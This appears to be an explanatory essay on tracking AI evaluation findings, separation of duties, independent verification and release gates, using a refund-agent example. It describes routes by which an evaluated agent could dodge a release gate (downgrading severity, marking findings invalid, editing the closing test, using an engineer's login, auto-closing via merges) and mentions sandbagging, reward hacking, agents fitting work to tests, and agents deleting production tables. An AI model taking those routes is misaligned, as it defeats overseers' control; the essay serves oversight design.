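# Closing AI evaluation findings and blocking deployment on serious failures

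## What an evaluation finding is and what the rule requires

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves under chosen conditions. Developers run evaluations before releasing a system and often again after changing it. Many of the systems now tested are AI agents, which pair a language model with software tools so that they can issue a payment or change a database as well as write text. When an evaluation exposes a weakness, people have to repair it, judge whether the repair worked, and decide whether to allow use of the system in the meantime.

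Information security, weapons engineering and banking have written procedures for such decisions. A four-part rule applies these procedures to AI evaluation. Every finding has an owner. The agent under evaluation cannot close a finding about itself. An open finding of critical or high severity blocks deployment unless a written policy permits someone to accept the risk. There are some risks that nobody may accept.

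Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent may refund up to $200 without human approval. Testers run 200 adversarial trials, conversations in which they pose as customers and try to persuade the agent to exceed that limit. In three trials, the agent refunds more than $200.

### From a test result to a finding

A finding is a recorded failure or weakness that an evaluation has shown in a particular version of an AI system. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *assessment findings* also include satisfactory results. A raw test result, such as three failures in 200 trials, becomes a finding only after someone has checked that the failures are real and that the agent caused them.

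OpenAI lists several ways a raw result can mislead. A task may lack a file it needs, or the scorer may require details that the task never specified. The system may have seen the answers in training, may exploit a shortcut in the scorer, or may underperform on purpose because it recognises a test. El Filali and Bedar (2026) add in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent's failure can come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, the software that runs the trials. If the retailer's harness had logged Canadian dollars as US dollars, there might be no finding.

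*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification for evaluation records, turns this check into formal rules. The evidence has to show what the agent did. A message from the "customer" claiming that a manager approved $500 shows only an attempted manipulation. The agent's call to the refund tool and the tool's reply show that the attempt worked. Three of the seven possible verdicts on a claim mean that the evaluation went wrong rather than the agent, and an undecided claim never counts as a pass. Failed claims about the same behaviour form one finding, so the retailer has one finding, not three. The original failure stays on the record even if it does not recur in a later run. Bousetouane works for the company that maintains the specification, and the paper demonstrates it on reference cases but does not test whether it improves teams' release decisions.

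A finding also records a weakness that a score can hide. The refund agent passed 197 of 200 trials, or 98.5%. A Microsoft triage guide blocks release when an agent's safety and compliance score falls below 95%, so on that threshold alone the agent would be released with its weakness unfixed. Microsoft warns that scores don't immediately show whether an agent is ready.

An incident, unlike a finding, is an event in which a system did harm or took unauthorised action, and to which people must respond. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026; a CVE is a public identifier for a known software flaw) describes a case that shows the difference. Three developers ran coding agents with approval prompts switched off, on machines holding credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers meant to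 rebuild, so nobody lost any data and the organisation declared no incident. But no control would have stopped the same command against a table that mattered. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security vendor and cannot release the underlying records, so the case illustrates the distinction but does not show how common such exposures are.

The refund agent's overpayments happened in a test, so the retailer lost no money. If a real customer had received the overpayments, the retailer would have had to contain the incident and would still have needed to record the weakness as a separate finding.

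### The record and its severity

Someone unfamiliar with the test should be able to tell from the record what to do next, and seven fields are enough for that.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, instructions, tools and permissions under test | The build that the testers ran |
| Evidence | Proof of what the system did | Three transcripts with the matching refund-tool calls |
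| Severity | Rank by the harm the weakness could cause | High |
| Remediation owner | A named person who answers for the repair and can change the system | The engineer in charge of refunds |
| Due date | The deadline for the repair | Seven days after opening |
| Closing test | The test that the repaired version must pass | 299 new adversarial trials with no refund above $200; valid refunds still go through |
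| Status | The finding's place in its life cycle | Assigned |

Salomon and colleagues would add the period of exposure, any compensating controls (safeguards outside the model that limit harm while the weakness remains), and the expiry date of any exception. The closing test should be in the record before the repair starts, because an owner who writes it afterwards can choose one that the repair happens to pass. It should also cover what the agent is supposed to do, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass a test that only checks for refunds above $200. In a demonstration with a bank-support agent, Microsoft froze the test cases, changed one thing at a time, and measured both forbidden behaviour and the permitted behaviour that the product had to keep.

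Severity has four levels. The deadlines below come from *Remediation Tracking*, a January 2026 playbook in a community framework for financial firms that use AI agents; the definitions are in plain language.

| Severity | What the weakness could cause | Example in a customer-service agent | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death, grave injury, or very large or irreversible harm | It reveals the payment details of every customer | 24 hours |
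| High | Serious harm or substantial loss that the organisation can still contain | It overpays anyone who finds the right wording | 7 days |
| Medium | Limited harm that staff can correct | It denies a refund that a human later grants | 30 days |
| Low | Little beyond annoyance | It words a correct answer clumsily | 90 days |

The playbook defines "critical" in terms of active breaches, regulatory violations and effects on production, which suits a live service. Before release, nothing has happened, so a finding has to be ranked by what could happen, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

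### From opened to closed

An evaluator confirms the failure and opens a finding. A manager assigns it to a remediation owner, who changes the system and marks the finding as fixed. This is only the owner's claim, so the finding stays pending verification until somebody runs the closing test on the new version. If the version passes, an authorised person closes the finding; if it fails, the finding goes back to the owner. *Remediation Tracking* also separates "pending verification" from "closed", and its template has separate lines for the person who verified the repair and the person who closed the issue. It sets a target of fewer than 5% of issues reopened, which is a useful signal only if somebody keeps retesting closed issues, since a team that never retests will easily meet it.

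Some findings are handled without a repair. An evaluator may mark a finding invalid because the harness was at fault, or a duplicate because another record covers the same weakness. A duplicate should link to the surviving record, and its evidence should be added there. An authorised person may also accept a finding, which means deciding to proceed although the weakness remains. Practice differs on how acceptance changes the record. For Salomon and colleagues, it can end a vulnerability's open state. *Remediation Tracking* classes a postponed repair as "deferred" and gives it a review date. Deferral is safer, because an accepted refund flaw can still lose the retailer money and needs another review when the exception expires.

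A finding stays closed only for the version that passed the closing test. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model for the UK public sector published on the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) site, presumes that a service will pause when a supplier changes the underlying model, until the service's team has validated it again. The retailer would likewise have to rerun the closing test if the model changed, even if the chat window stayed the same.

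### How many clean trials a closing test needs

Suppose the repaired agent still fails with probability p in any one trial. It passes that trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A run with no failures is convincing when an agent with an unacceptable failure rate p would rarely produce one. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so a run of n trials needs (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p trials.

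| To bound the failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A small retest is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. If the refund agent's true failure rate was 1.5% and the repair did nothing, the agent would still complete 20 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, and 200 trials about 4.9% of the time. Repeating the original 200 trials without a failure is just about enough to rule out the old rate. A retailer that wants to show that the rate is below 1% needs 299 trials without a failure.

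The 95% describes the method's error rate, not the chance that this particular agent is safe. It also assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand and ran the test once. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 299-trial test about one time in twenty. If its owner runs the whole test 14 times and keeps the best run, the agent has about a 50% chance of passing.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Rewording one script 299 times yields far less information than 299 different attempts, because a single weakness in the agent can determine the outcome of every rewording. Frozen cases show whether a change affected known failures. But a repair can work on those cases and not on similar ones, so estimating the remaining failure rate requires new cases.

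Trials must also come from the conditions in which the agent will work. Microsoft cautions that the results of its bank-support demonstration, which used synthetic cases, do not show how often failures occur in production. The refund agent's 1.5% rate comes from testers who were trying to break it. Most customers never try, so the rate in production might be much lower, but it could also be higher if one customer finds a wording that works and posts it online.

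Where ordinary code can enforce the limit, using it is better for the retailer than counting trials. If the refund tool rejects any payment above $200, the agent can't overpay that way, whatever it decides. The closing test can then focus on ways around the block, such as two refunds of $150 on one order.

### The four parts and where they come from

The duty to name an owner comes from the practice of assigning corrective actions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, requires a "plan of action and milestones," a document that lists the repairs planned for each weakness found in an assessment and is updated at set intervals. The AI rule also requires a named person with the power to make the change, because a finding assigned to "the platform team" can wait indefinitely.

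The rule bars the evaluated agent from closing its own findings. This applies separation of duties, the principle that nobody approves their own work. *Control 2.8*, from the same community framework as *Remediation Tracking*, gives an agent's developer, reviewer, approver and release manager separate permissions. NIST warns that people being audited who have privileged access to the system may alter the audit records. An AI agent with write access to the issue tracker is in the same position, as are its copies, sub-agents and any process it controls. The rule requires permissions that prevent all of them from setting a finding's status to "closed".

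The rule blocks deployment through a release gate, a check that a version must pass before it goes into a given use. Bousetouane's *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that the gate should not rely on an average score alone, because good results elsewhere can hide a defect that should have been decisive. Its "hard blocks" include an unresolved governance finding and a breach in the use of tools, and either one prevents release whatever the overall score.

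A system passes the gate through formal risk acceptance. Under NIST's catalogue, a senior official authorises a system before it starts operating and explicitly accepts the risk. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, as AcqNotes reproduces it, a representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, and each decision goes into a hazard tracking system. The rule's fourth part limits this power to accept risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise calls for unacceptable-risk thresholds, meant to prevent a substantial probability of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

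None of these documents contains all four parts. NIST's catalogue has repair plans, independent assessors and an accountable official, but its authorisation control sets no severity at which the official must refuse authorisation. CDDO comes close, with named owners, phase gates and a list of minimum conditions a service must meet to be accepted, but it ties its gates to risk tiers and performance floors and does not bar an agent from closing its own findings. In banking, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued with two other US regulators in April, would be a natural place for such a rule, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. For the models it covers, regulators generally expect validation before first use and allow exceptions for urgent business needs under compensating controls, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue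 Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

The comparison does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act and NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework look unlikely to provide a standard for the four-part rule, because El Filali and Bedar find that both call for evaluation without specifying what would count as enough. The rule is best read as a combination of established practices without the authority of a standard.

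The rule also leaves two disputes unsettled. The first is over who may close a finding. The rule excludes only the evaluated agent, so the retailer could let the engineer who made the repair sign it off, require an independent verifier, or assign the job to a different AI system. The second is over what the retailer may deploy while the finding is open. Some would allow nothing until the repair passes. Others would allow a restricted version if a named official signs for it, but they still disagree about which risks no official should be able to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that, for the most advanced models too, it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

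## The view that only an independent party may close a finding

The strictest view is that only an independent verifier may close a finding. The verifier can be a person or a system, as long as the people behind the repair do not run, instruct or reward it. This excludes both the engineer who made the repair and the evaluated agent.

One reason to require an independent party is that the evidence for a repair may otherwise come from the system whose behaviour is in doubt. Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent examine the three overpayments and propose a repair. The agent rewrites its own instructions, tests the new version in some conversations, and reports that it no longer refunds more than $200. That report may be accurate, but if the agent is still defective, the defect may also have affected which conversations it tried and how it read the results. The retailer would receive much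 the same report whether the repair had worked or failed, so it has to treat the report as a claim and get someone else to test it.

### How a builder's own evidence goes wrong

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, examine this problem in coding agents, which write software, test it themselves and then declare it ready. They describe three ways a builder's tests can pass without giving much assurance.

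If an agent keeps revising its work until the tests pass, passing becomes the goal. The refund agent might learn to refuse the exact wording in the three transcripts and still overpay a customer who words the request differently. An agent can also misread a requirement and repeat the mistake in both the repair and the tests. If it thinks the $200 limit applies to each payment, when the retailer meant each order, it will allow two $150 refunds on one order and its tests will pass. Or the repair may be right but the tests too narrow. An agent that limits the total per order but tests only single refunds has no evidence that the limit holds when a refund is split, and its tests won't catch a later update that breaks the limit for split refunds.

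Sion and April looked for these problems in a pre-registered experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. A coding agent built three small services from written specifications and tested its own work. A verifier, which used the same AI model in a fresh conversation, wrote separate tests. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services in which they or other AI models had planted 46 faults. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught an average of 85.1% of the faults, and the verifier's caught 95.4%.

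The builder's and verifier's tests tied on 34 faults, while the verifier's did better on 11 and the builder's on one. The faults that the builder missed tended to involve subtle interactions that it had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, one service had to recognise a repeated payment request as coming from the same user even if that user had logged in again. In ten opportunities to catch two planted faults of this kind, the verifier's tests succeeded six times and the builder's never did.

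This is evidence that builders test too little. Every program the builder produced was correct, so the experiment gives no evidence that builders approve defective work and could not measure how often an independent check would stop a bad release. It also did not test an agent judging its own conduct, which is harder to specify than a small Python program. Sion and April's evidence that agents fit their work to the tests comes from earlier research with larger tasks, in which agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

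### What makes a verifier independent

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt these to AI agents. A technically independent verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or test files, and may use a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success.

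At the retailer, the verifier would be a tester who writes new test conversations before reading the agent's account of its repair, reports to someone other than the head of refunds, and gets no bonus for an on-time launch. A tester can have one kind of independence and lack another. For example, an outside consultant who reuses the owner's test script doesn't report to the owner's manager but still shares the owner's blind spots.

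Using another company's model to avoid shared blind spots did not help in the experiment. That verifier caught 85.1% of the planted faults, the same as the builder's own tests and fewer than the verifier that shared the builder's model. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the other company's model may have been weaker. They also cite older work by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately developed versions of a program tended to fail in related ways.

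In Sion and April's framework, the verifier supplies evidence and a person makes the release decision, so the success of the same-model verifier doesn't mean a copy of the refund agent may close the finding. Copies also count as part of the evaluated agent under the four-part rule.

The framework also bars the verifier from making repairs, because a verifier that fixes a fault becomes a second builder with its own fix to defend. The verifier should instead return a counterexample, a reproducible case showing the input, the behaviour and the requirement that the behaviour broke. For the refund agent, that might be a conversation in which a customer got two $150 refunds on one order. The owner receives the conversation but not the rest of the test or a suggested fix.

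### Who may change the record

The evaluated agent may propose a repair and attach evidence, but neither it nor any identity it controls may close the finding. An identity is an account, key or token through which a person or program acts. The table shows how this view applies to the retailer's issue tracker.

| Action | Evaluated agent and its identities | Remediation owner | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
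| Open a finding | May open one | May open one | Anyone with evidence |
| Assign an owner | No | May ask for a transfer | The manager responsible for the system |
| Change the severity | May comment | May request a change | Independent verifier |
| Edit the closing test | No | May report an error | Independent verifier |
| Mark as invalid or duplicate | May submit evidence | May request it | Independent verifier |
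| Close | May attach evidence of a repair | May mark the repair as ready for testing | Independent verifier |

The agent can safely open findings because doing so only adds an obligation, and a mistaken finding just takes up some of a verifier's time. Closing findings is riskier because a mistaken closure can put a defective agent in front of customers.

The middle rows are there because an agent can stop a finding from blocking release without setting its status to "closed". The release gate blocks only on critical and high findings, so lowering the refund finding from high to medium would release the agent at once. Marking the finding invalid or as a duplicate of a closed finding would also release it. Changing the system version on the record, so that the finding seems to concern an older build, could do the same.

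An edit to the closing test takes effect later, when a verifier applies the test. If someone reduced the requirement from 299 clean trials to 20, the agent would probably pass without any repair, and the verifier who then closed the finding would be following the record correctly.

A tracker can catch most of these edits by calculating the gate's result before and after each proposed change. If the result would go from "block" to "allow", the change amounts to a closure and should need the same permission. This check misses edits to the closing test, because they don't affect the gate's result until somebody runs the test, so the tracker has to lock that field separately.

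A mistaken finding can still be corrected. If the test harness recorded Canadian dollars as US dollars, the refund agent may be the first to notice, and it can attach the relevant log to the finding. The verifier then checks the log and marks the finding invalid.

The tracker has to enforce these permissions at the point where the record changes. Hiding the "Close" button from an agent achieves little, since agents usually work through the tracker's API, the interface that lets other programs send it commands. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) specifies a suitable check for a different kind of record, the company documents that AI agents consult. In the system's "governed" mode, a new document starts as a draft that agents cannot use. Someone with reviewer rights has to publish it, and authors can't publish their own versions even if they have those rights. The API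 that changes a document's status applies the rule, so a faulty or malicious program can't avoid it by skipping the normal screens. A tracker for findings could likewise refuse a request to close a finding if it comes from whoever proposed the repair.

ContextNest proposes an approval rule but does not test whether it enforces separation. Its experiments measure whether the system retrieves the right documents, and nobody tries to evade the rule. The default mode approves new documents automatically, so a team has to turn the separation on. Impersonation is also outside the design's scope. If the refund agent can use an engineer's login, the tracker will record two identities even though one agent controls both.

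The retailer therefore needs a list of everything through which the agent can act, including sub-agents, scheduled jobs, stored credentials and automations. GitHub, for instance, can automatically close an issue when someone merges a code change whose description says it fixes the issue. An agent with permission to merge code could close a finding this way without permission to close findings. Having agents approve one another's requests does not solve the problem. Jing notes in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) that separation of duties relies on nobody being able to approve their own request, and agents that can route approvals through each other can approve their own.

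### The retest

The verifier writes the closing test when the finding opens, and specifies the kinds of manipulation that the trials must cover. Once the owner marks the repair as ready, the verifier takes four steps:

1. Repeat the three conversations that produced the original overpayments.
2. Run new adversarial conversations that neither the owner nor the agent has seen.
3. Run ordinary refund requests, to make sure the agent still does its job.
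4. Record exactly which version took the test, so that the gate can reject any other.

To measure how far success on visible tests overstates a program's correctness, Sion and April define an *evaluation gap* as

P(pass the visible tests) − P(pass the hidden tests),

where both sets of tests come from the same specification. A similar comparison works for individual trials. If the repaired refund agent resists every familiar attack but only 97% of new ones, the gap is three percentage points, and the repair probably fits the old transcripts too closely.

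Hidden tests can be wrong as well. In a pilot with 20 standard programming tasks, Sion and April found no gap on one benchmark and a gap of ten points on another. The gap came from one task whose hidden tests required behaviour that the specification did not mention. A verifier would make the same mistake by failing the refund agent for paying exactly $200, which the retailer allows.

The verifier should draft its trials before studying the repair. In Sion and April's framework, the verifier first designs tests from the specification alone and freezes them, then reads the code and adds more. The first-stage tests caught more planted faults than those added later. Of 230 opportunities (46 faults in each of five runs), both stages caught the fault in 186, only the first in 27, and only the second in seven.

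When a trial fails, the owner gets the conversation that caused the failure. That conversation is now a known case, so the next retest needs new conversations. A trial that does not run properly counts neither for nor against the repair. Sion and April discovered after their experiment that their test software had called some tests without the inputs they needed and recorded them as failures. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They recommend that test software reject a test it can't execute rather than report a failure.

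The tested version has to match the one the retailer will deploy. For the parts it holds, the retailer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when a file changes, and have the gate compare fingerprints. It can't do this for a model on a supplier's servers, so it has to rely on the supplier's version label.

Two hundred new trials without an overpayment would bound the repaired agent's failure rate at only about 1.5%, above the 1% limit, so the finding would stay open. The retailer can keep those results and run 99 more trials on the same version, but one overpayment among the 99 would fail the whole test.

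If the retailer allows several attempts, each should be harder to pass. For three attempts, it can require 408 clean trials in each, so that an agent that still fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing at least one. The retailer should set both numbers when the finding opens, and the record should include the failed attempts.

### What happens while people argue

A finding can also stay unresolved because its owner disputes it or the retest never happens. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose rules for both situations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Their audits check whether researchers at AI companies still understand the work that AI systems produce under their direction. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and meet with the people responsible for it to question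 them. The people questioned may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers.

Each audit is in one of six states.

| State | Effect on release | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No restriction | Nothing further is compulsory |
| Conditional Pass | The team must fix a lesser gap by a deadline | Auditors check the remediation |
| Failure | Releases that depend on the work pause | Auditors check the remediation |
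| Unable to Assess | Same restrictions as a failure | The audit meeting takes place |
| Appeal Pending | Existing restrictions stay in force | A review board decides the appeal |
| Remediation Verified | The restrictions end | Work resumes |

The responsible manager owns the remediation after a conditional pass, and an executive owns it after a failure. When owners think they have finished, they notify the auditors, who hold a follow-up and decide whether the problem is gone. An auditor who contributed to the work or supervised it has to withdraw.

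In an ordinary tracker, a team could avoid a failure by never finding time for the meeting, or lift a restriction simply by objecting to it. The "Unable to Assess" and "Appeal Pending" states prevent this. The retailer could adopt both rules unchanged, so that a finding stays open if its retest does not happen, and deployment stays blocked while someone considers whether the finding is invalid.

The proposal has no record of use, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe their grading criteria as immature. The pilot they suggest would not restrict development or release. Parts of Sion and April's framework are also untested. Their experiment compared tests written by builders with tests written by verifiers, but it did not produce the reports a person would use to decide on release. They call for a further study of whether such reports improve those decisions.

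### What established practice requires

The older fields agree that someone other than the builder should check important work. They differ on how far removed that person must be.

NIST's security catalogue lists separation of duties as a separate control, AC-5. Jing notes that another control, AU-9, protects audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. The catalogue also requires a plan of action and milestones under CA-5, but the plan does not determine who may remove a repair from the list. According to Sion and April, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, scales both the required verification and its independence with the level assigned to the software. Under a similar scale, the retailer's engineer could close a finding about clumsy wording, but only an independent verifier could close the refund finding.

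US bank supervision has explicit guidance on closing findings. When Federal Reserve examiners find a serious deficiency, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank correct it. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners not to repeat the validation of a repair unless the bank's internal audit had an unsatisfactory rating. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, replaced that statement in April. Examiners now assess the internal auditors' validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may validate the repair themselves if the bank has no internal audit function, or if internal audit is ineffective or has not validated the repair.

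Bank staff therefore make the repair, internal auditors validate it, and the examiner closes the finding. Letting the bank's own employees validate the repair is less independence than the strict view might seem to demand, but someone outside the bank still decides whether to close the finding.

Guynn and Williams also require examiners to describe each deficiency plainly enough that a typical bank employee can tell what the corrected state would be, which is close to writing the closing test when the finding opens. Unlike the strict view, they require examiners to end the matter promptly once the bank has fully corrected the deficiency, without waiting to see whether the correction lasts, and to issue a new one if it doesn't. Closing this early is reasonable for an AI agent only if somebody keeps testing the agent afterward, because a supplier can change the underlying model without the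 retailer changing anything.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the April 2026 interagency guidance on banks' models, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes. But the guidance puts the rigour of a review above organisational structure and allows developers to do some of the testing. It supports independent judgement without requiring a separate department. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, but the OCC says the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them.

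The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers, meaning the biggest companies that build the most advanced models, to retain an independent third party for an annual audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines the company's compliance with the Act and the internal controls that support it. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result and must be the only financial interest between the two parties.

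The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. An annual auditor could notice that a company lets engineers close findings about their own repairs. But reviewing compliance once a year is different from retesting each repair before release, and a company could meet the audit duty while letting its own staff close individual findings.

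The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it gives the auditor no legal power to keep a finding open.

### Outsiders know less about the system

An engineer who has spent years on the refund tool may know that store credit goes through a separate system with no $200 limit. An outside tester might never think to try store credit. Outsiders can also mistake correct behaviour for a fault, as happened in Sion and April's experiment. With the verifier that used both stages of testing, a gate that trusted the raw results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The faulty test software caused some of these blocks, but running the affected tests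 properly removed only six, leaving eight. A retailer that treated every failed trial as final might hold back many good repairs.

This is a good reason to involve the builder in the retest, but a weaker reason to let the builder decide the outcome. During the experiment, the builder could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification, and one such rejection correctly explained what was wrong with the test software. The refund engineer can likewise tell the verifier about store credit and challenge a trial that misreads the limit. Bodkin and colleagues propose that external auditors stay with a company for an extended period and be onboarded like new technical staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to engage independent evaluators with employee-like access, which would make that easier.

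Not seeing the code had some advantages too. Verifiers that worked from the specification alone still caught 90.6% of the planted faults, more than the builder's own tests did. They also raised questions that the builder never did about parts of the specification that Sion and April had deliberately left vague, such as whether an empty payment key was valid.

### People under pressure may also close too early

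The refund engineer may have a launch date to meet, and a tester who works for the same manager may feel the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues accept that internal auditors may also be pressed to let a scheduled release go ahead, and that external auditors may depend on the company for revenue or continued access to its models.

Their data on software development also suggest that human checking is becoming less thorough. They counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code on changes to public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest, excluding accounts that submitted changes in bulk. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers paid less attention, and private projects may differ, but these figures hardly support the claim that a human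 signature is enough.

The objection succeeds against a policy that restricts only agents, but not against the stricter view, which bars both the engineer and the agent from closing the finding because both have a stake in the repair and produced the evidence for it. The objection also shows that the verifier's own position needs protection. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory external audits, with an auditor whom the company does not choose, a strong safeguard. Illinois partly provides this safeguard by protecting the auditor's fee, but it lets the developer hire the auditor.

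Few retailers could afford an outside auditor for every finding. A cheaper check is to have someone who closed none of the findings retest a random sample of them. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to detect a problem of a given size, and the same arithmetic applies here. If a quarter of the closures were unsound, and a retest always exposed an unsound one, 17 retests would find at least one with 99% probability. If only one closure in 20 were unsound, it would take 90 retests for the same probability, and 17 would miss the problem about 42% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose a team that habitually closes findings too early, but it is a poor way to catch a single serious bad closure, so each critical or high finding still needs an independent retest.

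## The view that AI systems may check and close most findings

Independently retesting every finding takes time that organisations may not have, so some people want AI systems to do most of the checking and closing. StrongDM, a company whose AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement, takes the most extreme position. Its instructions to those agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", as Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. A more defensible version of this view lets AI systems close findings of low and medium severity and leaves high and critical ones to people.

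### More work than people can review

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. A typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck. These figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product. The company cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but the extra lines still have to be reviewed.

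Independent researchers found the same pressure at a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. The company roughly reached its goal after ten months, but by then the load on each reviewer had doubled too. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

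The rates at which developers reversed or fixed merged changes stayed about the same. This suggests that the shift to automated review did not let many more ordinary faults through. These rates are weaker evidence about serious faults, which are rare and can go unnoticed for a long time.

A backlog of findings can grow in the same way. Suppose the retailer's evaluations produce 30 findings a week, AI systems repair them quickly, and the testers can retest 20 repairs a week. The queue grows by ten repairs a week, so after ten weeks a new repair waits five weeks for its retest. If an earlier version of the agent is already in service, customers keep using it with its known faults while the repair waits. Anthropic describes a similar problem in computer security. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, an AI model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities,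 and the bottleneck moved from finding them to patching them.

Automated checks are also easy to repeat. A script that looks for refunds above $200 applies the same rule to every version and costs almost nothing to run after each change. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it merges. The company's retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. The other two-thirds would still have reached users, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

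AI review doesn't necessarily relieve the people it is meant to help. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Supporters of automated closure can reasonably reply that when a person still has to approve every change, an AI review adds comments to read without removing a decision, so it may save much time only if the AI can make the decision itself.

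### Repairing, verifying and closing

The argument from volume mainly supports two uses of AI other than letting an agent close findings about itself, although people often take it to justify that.

Even the strict view allows an agent to repair a finding without judging the repair. A different AI system can then verify the repair, as in Sion and April's experiment. The verifier can make mistakes, but it has no part in the repair.

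An agent counts as closing its own finding when its judgement, or that of a copy or sub-agent, stops the finding from blocking release. The four-part rule forbids this at every severity, even when the finding is only about a clumsily worded answer.

Supporters of automation can accept that prohibition. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) studies "loops", reusable instructions that keep a coding agent working until a check stops it. He prefers checks that don't depend on judgement, such as a test with a fixed correct answer. If a loop needs an AI judge, he says, the judge should be a different model. Of 50 published loops, half relied mainly on a deterministic test, which always gives the same result for the same input, another fifth on a fixed rule, and 22% on an AI judge. Macedo classified the loops from their catalogue entries and did not run them, so these figures describe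 how people design checks but don't measure how well the checks work.

### AI systems that repair alignment failures

The best evidence that AI systems can repair behavioural failures comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to retrain other models to remove ten unwanted behaviours.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents had to reduce |
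|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately represents as false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
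| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the output |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, submitted the result for scoring, and tried again. A separate evaluator did the scoring, using three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. On each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

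closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

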